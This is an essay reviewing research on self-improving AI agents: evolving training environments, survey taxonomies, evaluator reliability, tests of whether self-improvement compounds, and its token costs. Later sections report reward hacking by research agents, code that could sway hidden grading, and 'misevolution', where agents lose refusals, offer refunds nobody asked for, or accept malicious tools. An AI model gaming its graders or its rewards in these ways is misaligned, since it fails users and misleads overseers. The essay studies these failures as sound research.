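A responsive environment is of little use if its rewards are wrong. For *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 47,678 terminal environments from public sites and kept only 127 after checking quality, solvability and difficulty. They found corrupted environments and checkers that did not match the instructions. Many of the rejected environments may instead have been too easy, since a task was kept only if Claude Opus 5 failed at least half of its attempts.

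In their own system, a reference solution must pass the checker and an empty solution must fail. These tests catch only basic faults. For example, a checker that checks only that a converted file exists, without reading the dates, would pass both tests. A language model therefore also reviews each environment against a list of quality criteria. During development, people examined the accepted environments and added a criterion for every fault they found, until they found no more.

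Zeng and colleagues tried having leading models write RLVE's environments, but some of the questions were ambiguous and some of the checkers unreliable, so they wrote all 400 themselves. Li and colleagues consider methods for checking correctness well established, and see more need for research on whether environments are diverse, complex and realistic enough. But the public collections suggest that many developers do not apply the available checks thoroughly.

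Realistic tasks are hard to check automatically. Gandhi and colleagues write that their tasks resemble programming competitions more than the vague requests people make. A real customer might write "the dates look wrong", and the agent might need to ask a question before starting. Simulated users can provide such conversations, but an agent may learn to please one simulator. Liu and colleagues address this in SCOPE, which trains the agent with a population of simulated users, including earlier versions of them. Other systems, such as WebEvolver, train a model to predict how websites respond and correct it with data from the agent's later attempts.

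Tasks based on an agent's failures can also be too narrow. The agent can fail only in situations that its existing tasks contain, and as it improves, it provides fewer failures to build on. Fan and colleagues therefore made environments harder without consulting the agent. Starting from an existing task, a system led by Claude Opus 5 made up to 15 successive changes, each of one of three kinds. For date conversion, it might add a step that loads the results into a database, place the files in a damaged archive, or require a rarer skill. They estimate a task's difficulty as

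$$D = \sum_{t=1}^{L}\big[-\log p(\sigma_{t-1}) - \log p(\kappa_t \mid \sigma_{t-1})\big]$$

where L is the number of steps, σ is the situation at each step and κ is the skill it requires. The probabilities measure how common these are in general rather than for one agent, so a task is harder if it is longer or involves rarer situations or skills. Because the reference solution shows that a task is solvable, the system can also keep tasks that no current model solves, which Endless Terminals would discard.

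The agent's results still affect when it sees each task. It starts with the earliest version and moves to the next once more than six of its eight attempts succeed. In the first 50 training steps, this schedule produced more tasks that the agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed than choosing versions at random did.

Fan and colleagues compared their method with two others, using the same number of training environments. The co-evolution method built new tasks from the agent's failures and repeated this every 50 steps. The third method merged tasks that the agent had failed into longer ones. The table gives the best success rate of two open models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 during 200 steps of training:

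| How the environments became harder | 27 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Successive changes made without the agent | 71.5% | 64.9% |
| New tasks from the agent's failures | 62.9% | 55.1% |
| Merged tasks | 60.0% | 52.8% |

The lead of nearly nine points or more is large, but Fan and colleagues tested the models every ten steps and reported the peak, which somewhat inflates every method's score. A co-evolution method that responded more often than every 50 steps might also have done better. The result is a good reason not to derive all of an agent's tasks from its own mistakes, but it doesn't justify ignoring the agent's progress, which the winning method used to decide when to move on.

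Rising scores can also hide problems that are not visible from either side of a co-evolving system. Zong and colleagues list exploiting the evaluator, adapting too closely to one partner, and losing variety. They recommend testing agents with evaluators and partners that played no part in training, including earlier versions of their partners, and removing one component at a time to measure its contribution.

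The experiments also do not show how far an agent could get by building its own environments. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, Claude Opus 5 wrote the environments for all three methods, and much smaller models learned from them. Fan and colleagues plan to report experiments in which the same model builds the environments and learns from them.

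## How model-centric and environment-driven approaches differ

Surveys often divide self-evolving systems into model-centric methods, which draw on the model itself, and environment-driven methods, which rely on knowledge, experience and feedback from outside it. Developers can put their effort into more computation and self-generated data for the first, or into better tasks and checkers for the second. But surveys define the categories differently, and several well-known systems fit both.

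### How the surveys multiplied

Tao and colleagues published an early survey of self-evolution in language models in 2024. Ren and colleagues compared it with later surveys and judged that its main concerns were learning signals and evaluation, while the makeup of an agent and the question of which part changes were secondary.

Surveys of whole agents followed in 2025. Gao and colleagues organised theirs by what evolves, when, how and where. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) described a feedback loop with four components: the inputs, the agent system, the environment and the optimisers that change the agent. It also presented self-evolution as the latest of four stages, in which developers first trained models once, offline, then adapted them online, then coordinated several agents, and finally built groups of agents that evolve.

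The literature then grew quickly. For the July 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu collected 1,250 papers posted since the start of 2024, 74% of them from 2026. In the main part of the collection, the number of papers per quarter rose from single digits in early 2024 to about 500 in the second quarter of 2026. These figures probably exaggerate the growth somewhat, because the searches capped the number of results and favoured recent, busy topics.

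Many surveys from 2026 cover only one part of the field. Li and colleagues' survey, for example, covers environments. Zong and colleagues compared their classification scheme with those of nine other surveys and found little agreement on the main categories. One survey can therefore call a method "model-centric" while another calls it an example of co-evolution, even when both agree on how it works.

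### Xiang and colleagues' three classes

Xiang and colleagues proposed the best-known version of the division in February 2026:

- Model-centric self-evolution draws out ability that the model's weights already contain. It includes spending more computation on one answer and training on self-generated data. The training can use a dataset that the model has written in advance, or trial and error against itself or an outside environment.
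- Environment-centric self-evolution draws on the outside world. It includes searching for information, learning lessons from past attempts, improving memory and tools, and rearranging groups of agents.
- Model-environment co-evolution changes both sides. Several agents may train together and serve as one another's environment, or the tasks may adapt to the agent.

Xiang and colleagues argue for co-evolution, in which the environment develops along with the agent, because they see a weakness in each of the other classes. A model that relies on its own computation has no outside check, so its errors accumulate over successive rounds. It may also overrate reasoning that it finds probable but that often leads to wrong answers. An environment can provide an outside check, but if its rules, tasks and difficulty stay fixed, the agent eventually learns all it can from them and stops improving.

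The first part of this argument has good support. Models that revised their answers without outside information often made them worse, and R-Zero's majority votes became less accurate as its questions got harder. The second part needs qualifying because it treats an environment's tasks and its checker as one thing. The rules of Go never changed, yet AlphaGo Zero always had a suitable opponent because it played against itself. Absolute Zero's Python interpreter never changed either. An agent needs a growing supply of suitable tasks, but the checker can stay fixed, which also keeps scores from different rounds comparable.

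Co-evolution may not remove the limits entirely. Zong and colleagues combined learning curves from earlier papers on co-evolving systems. Performance improved in most settings, but the gains shrank as training went on and approached a plateau. Actual results may be worse, since they left out any curve that showed no improvement. They suggest that systems may have to change how they evolve to get past the plateau, but they found very few co-evolving systems that do this.

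### Systems that do not fit

Absolute Zero is the clearest problem for the three classes. Xiang and colleagues list it as model-centric, but in the same table they give a code executor as the source of its feedback, so their objection that model-centric methods lack outside verification doesn't apply to it. They acknowledge elsewhere that learning by trial and error depends on tools such as code executors, which keep a model from reinforcing its own biases. Some model-centric methods therefore already have what Xiang and colleagues consider the main benefit of an environment.

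R-Zero and GenEnv are hard to put in different categories because both train one model to write tasks of suitable difficulty for another. Xiang and colleagues list R-Zero as model-centric and GenEnv as co-evolution, although they also describe R-Zero's mechanism as co-evolution. They possibly do so because R-Zero's two roles start as copies of the same model. But the copies then train separately, and each changes in response to the other. Zong and colleagues count tasks that one agent writes for another as part of the environment, because the writer does not compete or cooperate with the solver on the task itself. By that rule, R-Zero's environment evolves too.

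Xiang and colleagues define an agent as a language model together with its memory, tools and interface. But they class improvements to memory and tools as environment-centric, because these parts connect the agent to its surroundings and hold what it has learned there. For example, a saved note about date formats changes the agent, but the information in it came from a failed test.

This reasoning does not work because Xiang and colleagues do not always classify methods by where the information came from. Dynamic Cheatsheet saves rules and pieces of code for later problems. They class it as environment-centric, although they list its feedback as self-reflection. They class Reflexion as model-centric, although it also saves lessons, often after running tests. SPIRAL, which trains a model through self-play in games, appears in their tables for both classes.

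### What changes, and what judges the result

The labels combine two questions: which part of the system changes, and where the signal that guides the change comes from. The answers can vary independently, as these examples show:

| | The model judges its own work | Something outside the model judges it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights change | Self-Rewarding Language Models | Absolute Zero |
| The scaffold changes | Dynamic Cheatsheet | Darwin Gödel Machine |

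"Model-centric" could reasonably describe the top row or the left column. People can therefore easily disagree about whether the term covers Absolute Zero, which is only in the top row, or Dynamic Cheatsheet, which is only in the left column.

Ren and colleagues first divide methods by what changes, the weights or the scaffold. They then divide methods that change the weights by whether the training signal comes from examples the model generates, its judgements of its own answers, or experience from acting in an environment. Absolute Zero belongs to the last group. Ren and colleagues note that its model chooses its own tasks, which makes the boundary less clear, but the environment still determines whether an attempt succeeds. Their scheme is less informative about scaffolds. It divides them mainly by component, so it groups a memory built from test results with one built from self-reflection.

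Liu and colleagues classify what improves separately from what drives the improvement. Their first axis, "What Improves", covers outputs, the model, the scaffold, the environment and the improver. Their second, "Who Drives Improve", covers feedback from people, the environment and AI judges, along with "evolving feedback", in which the method of judging changes. They call the axes orthogonal, meaning that any kind of feedback can guide changes to any part.

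The second axis still mixes what the judge is with whether it changes. The "evolving" label describes only the change, so it could apply to either an AI judge or a set of tests that a team keeps revising. Liu and colleagues also arrange the field as a single series of seven milestones, so some systems appear more than once. Absolute Zero and R-Zero, for example, fall under both model training and co-evolution, which is reasonable because both their weights and their tasks change.

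Six systems from earlier sections show how much the labels leave out. The table also lists where the tasks come from, which neither of the two questions covers:

| System | What changes | Where the tasks come from | What judges the attempts | Xiang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Weights | Existing questions | Known answers | Model-centric | Model training, with feedback from the environment |
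| Absolute Zero | Weights | The model itself | Python interpreter | Model-centric | Model training and co-evolution |
| R-Zero | Weights of both copies | A trained Challenger | The Solver's majority vote | Model-centric | Model training and co-evolution |
| GenEnv | Weights of the agent and the task writer | A trained task writer | Checks supplied with each task | Co-evolution | Co-evolution |
| Reflexion | Stored reflections | Existing tasks | Known answers or tests, depending on the task | Model-centric | Scaffold (memory) |
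| Voyager | Library of programs | GPT-4, based on progress so far | GPT-4, using the state of the game | Environment-centric | Scaffold (skills) |

Four of the six systems are "model-centric", but their judges range from known answers to a vote among the model's own guesses. The column on judges is a better guide than either survey's label to whether a system is likely to reinforce its own mistakes.

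Separating the questions also makes experiments easier to interpret. To measure the effect of the signal, researchers should keep everything else the same, as the ACE experiment on financial documents did. Updating the same kind of playbook raised accuracy with correct answers as feedback but lowered it without them. GEPA's comparison with GRPO tested the other question, whether to change the prompt or the weights. That result is harder to interpret because GEPA could also learn from written feedback, whereas GRPO received only scores.

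Other ways of classifying these systems may predict failures better. In *Agentic Evolution*, the Sico Team at Microsoft reviewed about 300 papers and sorted them by what changes, by the "consolidation pathway" and by the pressure that selects some changes over others. The team reports that failures in consolidating an improvement depend on the pathway rather than on the part that changes. If so, knowing whether a system edits its memory or its weights would be of little help in predicting how it is likely to fail.

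### Does outside feedback matter most?

Xiang and colleagues call the external environment the "key driver" for getting past the limits of a model's ability. David Silver and Richard Sutton made a related argument in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, writing that AI had made great progress by imitating people, but that useful human data was running out in fields such as mathematics and programming. Human data also cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made. They therefore expected agents to learn mainly from their own experience, which grows as they act and can become more useful as they improve.

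Silver and Sutton think an agent's rewards should come from the consequences of its actions. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep instead of an expert's opinion of its advice. If experts rate advice without seeing the results, they may reject a good idea because it is unfamiliar, and an agent trained on their ratings will learn to avoid it. Silver and Sutton give AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, as an example of learning from experience. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by interacting with software that checks proofs.

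AlphaProof shows how powerful this approach can be when a checker is fast and accurate. A health assistant would get much slower and noisier feedback, and its reward could measure the wrong thing. If it were rewarded for hours of sleep, for example, it might learn to recommend sedatives. Silver and Sutton contrasted experience mainly with human data, not with model-generated data. Absolute Zero fits their argument well because it invents its own tasks and learns from the results of running code. Their essay therefore supports using outside checks, but not separating model-centric methods from other methods.

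Chen, Wang and Qu offer a more useful distinction by ranking evaluators according to how far a self-improving system can trust them:

| Rank | Evaluator | Main limitation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers | Apply only to formally stated tasks | AlphaProof |
| 2 | Running the result, as in tests and benchmarks | A wrong program can pass | Darwin Gödel Machine |
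| 3 | Trained judges and reward models | Limited by the judge's ability, and open to manipulation | WebRL |
| 4 | The model's own confidence or consistency | Cheapest, but easiest to game | R-Zero |

They observe that systems with higher-ranked evaluators have shown stronger self-improvement, though they call this a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law". The choice of tasks may explain part of the pattern. Proofs and programs are easy to check, but models have also seen many of them in training and can attempt them thousands of times at low cost.

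An agent needs accurate information about its mistakes, and sources outside the agent usually provide it better, though not always. WebRL's judge is separate from the agent it trains, but it made many mistakes, and an unreliable judge can train an agent to do the wrong thing. Reflexion ran its programming tests on an ordinary interpreter, but the model had written the tests, and some wrong solutions passed.

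Chen, Wang and Qu cite the Mirror Loop study as direct evidence that models need some outside information. Models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds on four kinds of tasks. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55% over the rounds, as the models increasingly rephrased their earlier answers. A single verification step in the third round raised the amount of new information again. However, the study measured how much the answers changed, not whether they improved.

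Accurate feedback cannot make up for an unstable training method, even though outside feedback may be the most important ingredient in many systems. Chen, Wang and Qu describe experiments by Lin in which models were trained on programming tasks with a reliable pass-or-fail reward. The success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero, and two standard ways of limiting changes to the model did not prevent this. The reward was correct, so the cause must have been in how the model learned from it.

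### The case for model-centric methods

Model-centric methods are often a cheap way to start, because a developer may need only a model and a set of questions, without building websites, writing checkers or paying people to label answers. Chen, Wang and Qu describe Self-Verified Distillation, in which a model answers questions that have no known answers, checks its own solutions and trains on those it accepts. The training improved the model's results in mathematics, science and programming. In an even simpler method, a model got better at writing code by training on its own samples without checking them, though nobody yet knows how far such methods can improve a model.

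Using more computation on each answer is less efficient, because the extra computation is needed every time. In one comparison of 34 ways to do this, the best result was 7.1 points above ordinary step-by-step reasoning but required about 20 times as much computation. Taking a vote among several answers stopped improving results early on.

Models probably also have abilities they do not fully use. Yang Yue and colleagues' results suggest that training can help a lot just by making a model's occasional successes more common. Chen, Wang and Qu cite evidence that a model's internal activity tracks whether its current attempt is going well, before it has written any criticism. This signal could help the model choose among its attempts without an outside judge.

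Whether this works depends on the kind of mistakes a model makes. Suppose the date-fixing agent reads an ambiguous date correctly in six of ten attempts and makes a different mistake in each of the others. A majority vote will pick the right answer, and training on it will help. But if the agent reads 03/04 as March 4 in nine of ten attempts when the customer means April 3, the vote will pick the wrong answer and training will reinforce it. Chen, Wang and Qu report that Tan and colleagues found this problem in training that ties rewards to confidence, where the mistakes the model is most certain about receive too much reward.

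Model-centric methods may be most valuable for tasks that have no automatic checker, such as writing an essay, holding a conversation or choosing a research question. Xiang and colleagues list the field's heavy reliance on easily checked tasks as a weakness. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and ranks answers according to written principles, and its rankings then guide training. Ren and colleagues point out that a developer can have this kind of judge assess helpfulness, accuracy or reasoning by changing its instructions. Writing a test for each of these would be much harder.

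Such judgements can still be unreliable in ways that are easy to miss. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a study of literary translation, with nine language models and seven language pairs, in which revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. Gains in faithfulness to the original were smaller and less consistent, so a reader who did not know the original language might overestimate the improvement. On SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 research proposals with soundness scores from human reviewers, twelve leading models generally overrated the proposals' soundness.

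Developers can combine the two approaches, for example by letting a model judge most answers and asking people to check a sample. Ren and colleagues recommend keeping some human labels, using different models to write and judge answers, and treating disagreement between judges as a sign of uncertainty. Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that systems tend to degrade if they learn only from themselves. No practical system has to learn this way, but nobody has established how much outside information is needed to prevent the degradation.

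## Testing whether self-improvement compounds, 2025 to 2026

Even with a reliable evaluator, a system's gains compound only if each improvement also helps it make the next ones. In a September 2026 survey, Wu, Wen and colleagues concluded that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that existing studies had not yet shown that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

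### What a test has to measure

Suppose an agent's benchmark score rises from 40 to 50, 60 and 70 over three rounds. To find out whether it has also become a better improver, researchers can give its original and latest versions the same starting agent to improve, with the same budget. These invented scores show two possible results:

| | Improving ability stayed flat | Improving ability rose |
|---|---|---|
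| The agent's own scores over three rounds | 40, 50, 60, 70 | 40, 50, 60, 70 |
| An agent at 40 after one round with the original improver (three runs) | 47, 50, 53 | 47, 50, 53 |
| An agent at 40 after one round with the latest improver (three runs) | 48, 49, 53 | 56, 59, 62 |

The agent's own scores are identical in both columns, so they don't show which case applies. A curve that levels off is ambiguous too, because the last unsolved tasks are usually the hardest. An improver that adds only 3 points when the score is already 80 may still be better than the original, which might have added none from there.

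The budget should cover testing changes as well as proposing them, since otherwise the newer improver may do better only because it made more attempts. Researchers also need to test the resulting agents on held-out tasks, because an improver may only have learned to exploit the tasks used for selection. Finally, they have to repeat the whole improvement run several times, because one lucky early change can determine how a run turns out, and testing the final agent on more tasks doesn't correct for this.

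A clear win in such a trial would meet Han and colleagues' L3, the level that requires a better improvement process. But for self-improvement to compound, the improver has to keep getting better over several generations, by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

### HyperAgents: an editable improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing its own code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that this holds only when the agent's tasks involve programming. An agent that gets better at writing poetry does not necessarily get better at editing its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine also uses a fixed procedure to decide what each agent should change.

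A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code. The system keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, while the language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

On programming tasks, HyperAgents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues also had it work on two other tasks together: predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions that train a simulated robot. The table gives the median held-out scores from five runs of 100 iterations:

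| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| HyperAgents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| HyperAgents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The editable meta agent clearly helped, but HyperAgents' lead over the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant. The initial score of zero on paper review also makes the progress look larger than it was, because the agent's only failure was not giving its answers in the required format.

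A second experiment measured improving ability directly. Zhang and colleagues took evolved hyperagents from these runs and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They then froze the meta agent and let it produce new task agents for 50 iterations. By combining old and new parts, they could see which one mattered:

| Meta agent | Task agent at the start | Median gain in held-out score |
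|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | 0.0 |
| Initial | Evolved | 0.100 |
| Evolved | Initial | 0.620 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.630 |

This is close to the trial described above, and the evolved meta agent won easily. It had given itself a record of past scores and a memory for conclusions, such as a note that one change had made the paper reviewer accept nearly everything. But the initial mathematics grader scored zero because of its output format, the same fault the meta agents had already dealt with in paper review. Some of the gain of 0.620 may therefore come from what the evolved agent had learned about output formats rather than from a general skill at improving agents.

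The third experiment let the meta agents keep changing for 200 iterations. Runs that started from evolved hyperagents reached a median score of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that started from the initial one, but the difference was not significant. Zhang and colleagues note that gains get harder at higher scores, which could hide a real advantage. On this evidence, though, starting from an evolved hyperagent gave an early lead that later mostly disappeared, whereas the lead should have grown if improvement had compounded.

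### Forecasting a change before testing it

A hyperagent normally learns what an edit does only after an expensive test. Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, added a forecaster, a program that asks a language model to predict the result:

1. The meta agent drafts an edit, and the forecaster predicts how the edited agent will do on each task.
2. If the predicted score is too low, the meta agent sees the forecast and revises the edit once.
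3. The system tests the edited agent whatever the forecast says, and records both the prediction and the result.
4. Every five generations, the meta agent rewrites the forecaster. The new version takes over only if it predicts the next five generations better than the old one.

The system asks for a revision when

$$\hat y - b < y_{\text{parent}}$$

where ŷ is the predicted score, *b* is the forecaster's average error so far and y is the parent's actual score. For example, suppose the parent scored 0.40 and the forecast is 0.46, but forecasts have been 0.08 too high on average. The corrected forecast is 0.38, so the meta agent revises its draft.

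Xie and colleagues scored each system by its best result so far, averaged over the whole budget, which rewards finding good agents early. On programming tasks, the forecasting system reached 0.306 over 40 generations and HyperAgents reached 0.210, a lead of 46%. When both systems had the same number of tokens, the lead was 10.9%. In a comparison of complete runs rather than equal token budgets, agents from the forecasting system gained 13.25 percentage points over the initial agent on 166 held-out tasks, and those from HyperAgents gained 5.42.

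For mathematics grading, they also paired a forecaster that had evolved on paper review and robotics with task and meta agents that had not evolved. Given the same number of tokens, the evolved forecaster did 2.3% better than a new one on the same measure, and the final agents were four percentage points more accurate on held-out problems. This test isolates the forecaster, one part of the improver, and shows a small benefit. But all five runs used the same evolved forecaster, so another might have done better or worse.

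### AIDE²: eight days of rewriting a research agent

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at the company Weco AI built AIDE² from two loops. In this system, a research agent is a program that repeatedly edits code to improve a measurable result, such as a model's accuracy.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a fixed budget in dollars. It tries edits, sees a public score for each, and returns one solution. The system then scores this solution on data that the agent never saw. The agent's grade is the average of these hidden scores over T tasks:

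$$g(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r^{\text{priv}}_t(\hat x_t)$$

where x̂ is the solution that agent *a* returns for task *t* and *r* is its hidden score. In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions and their grades and rewrites the best one. The rewrite replaces it only if its grade is higher.

In an eight-day run, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 achieved by a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites. Because the loop kept the highest of many noisy grades, the rise probably overstates the improvement somewhat.

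The first agent always built on its highest-scoring solution. The final agent instead divided its attempts among five approaches, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it also tried a different approach on the best solution. It worked from a short summary rather than the full history, which made a typical prompt 7 to about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. Shorter prompts can allow more attempts within a fixed budget.

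One change added a rule for avoiding solutions that scored well by luck, but the rule never altered the agent's choice on the held-out benchmarks. Another change repaired a hidden scoring script that had failed a whole set of test cases whenever one case crashed. The repair was legitimate, but it may explain some of the rise in the grade. It also shows that the agent's code could affect the hidden grading, so a different change could have raised the grade unfairly.

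The tests on four outside benchmarks are therefore more convincing than the grade. They covered programming contests, machine learning competitions, research code and weather forecasting. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four, although an earlier version, from step 47, beat the final agent on two. Weather forecasting was unlike anything in the selection tasks and brought some of the largest gains, but it was a single task with three runs.

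Srikanth and colleagues also tested for reward hacking. They had the agents speed up small programs for graphics processors, showing them only how fast each program ran in isolation, and then checked whether the speedup survived in real training runs. The first agent reward hacked in 55% of 38 cases and the final one in 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. Nothing in the loop had selected for less reward hacking. The final agent reward hacked in about nine fewer cases than the first, but only about three fewer than the human-built agent.

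During the eight-day run, the human-built agent made all the edits, and each accepted rewrite became the next version for it to edit. The run therefore shows lasting improvement in a research agent, but does not show that the agent became better at improving research agents.

Srikanth and colleagues examined that question separately in what they call the ignition test. They used both the evolved agent from step 47 and the human-built agent as the outer-loop editor, starting from the same research agent, in three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 with the evolved editor and 0.782 with the human-built one. Grades approached their final level after about 20 steps with the evolved editor and about 40 with the human-built one, but the runs varied too much to show that the evolved editor was faster.

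The test would have been hard to interpret even with a clearer result. It compared the evolved agent with the human-built agent that had edited it, not with the evolved agent's ancestor. The ancestor was simpler than the human-built agent and may have been a worse editor. If so, a draw would still mean that evolution had made the agent better at improving agents. A third group of runs with the ancestor as editor could settle this, but Srikanth and colleagues already considered further runs too expensive.

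### MASS: changing workflows and weights in turn

The systems above leave the language model unchanged. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, also trained the model, in a method they call MASS. It searches for good workflows, which are written instructions for dividing a task among copies of the same model. Each cycle has three stages:

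1. The model writes a workflow for each research task, carries it out, compares the result with its best so far and revises the workflow.
2. It carries out the best workflow for each task 18 times and ranks the results itself.
3. Training teaches the model to imitate the highest-ranked runs. The workflow is missing from the training prompts, so the model learns to divide up work without instructions.

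The updated model then begins the next cycle. Lee and colleagues ran two cycles with a 27-billion-parameter model. Without a workflow, the original model successfully delegated work in only one of 110 runs. After two cycles, the model did so in 87.

Models that played no part in the loop judged the results on three held-out research tasks. They preferred the first-cycle model to the original in 53.9% of decided comparisons, and the second-cycle model to the first-cycle one in 60.8%. The larger gain in the second cycle is consistent with compounding, but three tasks are far too few to establish it. Scores rose on four public research benchmarks, for example from 28.8% to 31.7% on ScienceAgentBench. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, fell from 37.3% to 35.2%, which is within the variation between runs.

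Lee and colleagues also tested whether the first-cycle model was a better improver than the original model. They had the original model carry out workflows designed by each. Judges preferred the results of the first-cycle model's workflows 64% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Because the same model did the work in both cases, the advantage must have come from the design of the workflows.

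This is good evidence that one cycle made the model better at improving workflows, even though it had trained only on solving tasks. How far the skill extends is less clear, because the 12 tasks in this comparison included the eight used for training. Lee and colleagues do not report the same comparison for the second cycle, so it is not known whether the ability kept rising. The model also became better at judging its own results. Its agreement with outside judges rose from 73% to 91% in the first cycle and to 93% in the second.

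### What the improvements cost

A system that improves itself also has to pay for the improvements. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, compared several methods on series of programming and command-line tasks. Each task counted only once, before the agent could learn from it. They define the tax as the tokens spent on self-improvement, including failed attempts:

$$N_{\text{total}} = N_{\text{task}} + N_{\text{RSI}}$$

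Their simplest method keeps one note of at most 2,048 tokens. After every four tasks, the model revises the note based on recent failures and uses the new version without testing it. The more elaborate methods included Meta-Harness and RRSI, which rewrite the scaffold's code, and EvoSkill, which writes skills. The table gives the results for one of the two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 89 command-line tasks:

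| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens for the tasks (millions) | Tokens for self-improvement (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 69.7% | 186 | 0 |
| ReasoningBank | 69.7% | 190 | 9 |
| EvoSkill | 71.9% | 182 | 716 |
| RRSI | 74.2% | 187 | 418 |
| Meta-Harness | 77.5% | 184 | 578 |
| One short note | 78.7% | 214 | 0.3 |

The note beat Meta-Harness by a single task but used less than a third as many tokens in total. Across both models and both kinds of task, it matched or beat Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI in accuracy while using 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. Verification, which meant rerunning agents on old tasks to compare versions, accounted for 75% to 94% of the tax for the three other methods. EvoSkill used 497 million tokens just to retest skills it already had.

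An improvement that takes many tokens to develop can still save tokens overall if the agent uses it for long enough. In the table, Meta-Harness's agents needed about 0.34 million fewer tokens per task than the agent with the note. If that saving continued and no more updates were necessary, it would offset the extra tokens Meta-Harness had used after about 1,700 tasks. In the programming tests, the agents lost everything they had learned after every 15 tasks, so the savings had much less time to accumulate.

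Skipping verification is also risky, because a method would then keep skills like those that lowered scores in Piao and colleagues' tests. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of recursive self-improvement, describes a compromise called ELITE. It creates several variants of a coding agent, then combines compatible changes by reading their code instead of running every variant on the tasks. ELITE raised a score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 85.6%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took 8.8 times as long.

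Verification is a bigger obstacle for improvers than for agents because each trial of an improver is an entire improvement run, with all of its own tests, rather than one set of tasks. Schmidhuber's 1987 proposal to evolve the rules for breeding programs multiplied the computation needed in the same way.

### When safety gets worse

Self-improvement can also change behaviour that nobody is measuring. In *AIDE²*, reward hacking happened to fall. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found harmful side effects in other systems and called them "misevolution".

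Shao and colleagues first tested models that had trained on self-generated tasks with Absolute Zero. All the models gave fewer safe responses after the training. When the researchers repeated the training on two models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. An agent that had learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures also stopped refusing some harmful requests and stopped avoiding phishing websites. These comparisons do not show that self-generated data caused the decline, since ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training.

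Safety also got worse in an agent whose weights stayed fixed. A coding agent spent three rounds collecting strategies from ordinary software repairs, with nothing malicious planted in its memory. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memory. If customers gave good ratings whenever they received a refund, a service agent may start offering refunds that nobody requested. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases of this kind, each with a history of past actions and feedback. In more than 60% of cases, leading models followed what had worked before, against the interests of the user or the business. Because the researchers wrote the histories, this figure doesn't show how often such histories arise in practice.

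Agents that wrote and reused their own tools introduced possible security flaws in over 76% of cases. They also failed to reject malicious tools from the internet nearly 93% of the time. A performance benchmark would miss most of these problems, because an agent that obeys every request can still repair software well. Unless the selection process includes safety tests, it won't favour safe behaviour that doesn't raise a self-improving system's score.

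### AI-led research in companies

Companies increasingly use AI to develop AI. Huxiu reports that leading laboratories have models write code, monitor experiments and work on training infrastructure. It also reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but that only 11.9% of proposed code changes there involve very little human interaction. The second figure is closer to measuring how much of the work AI does alone. Neither measures how much faster research goes, because people may still spend most of their time choosing experiments, reviewing code and waiting for results.

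If AI takes over a share *s* of the time a project needs and does that part instantly, the project speeds up by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

Suppose writing code takes a third of a project's time and AI does three quarters of the coding. Then *s* is 25%, and the project goes at most a third faster. This gain is useful, but it happens only once. For research to keep accelerating, the models it produces would have to take over more of the remaining work or make better research decisions, and those gains would have to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

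A company could test whether self-improvement compounds by giving successive models the same research project, with equal computing power and human help, and comparing how much each improves the same starting model. A rising share of AI-written code cannot replace that comparison, because the share can rise when engineers hand a model more routine work, even if the model has not become a better researcher.
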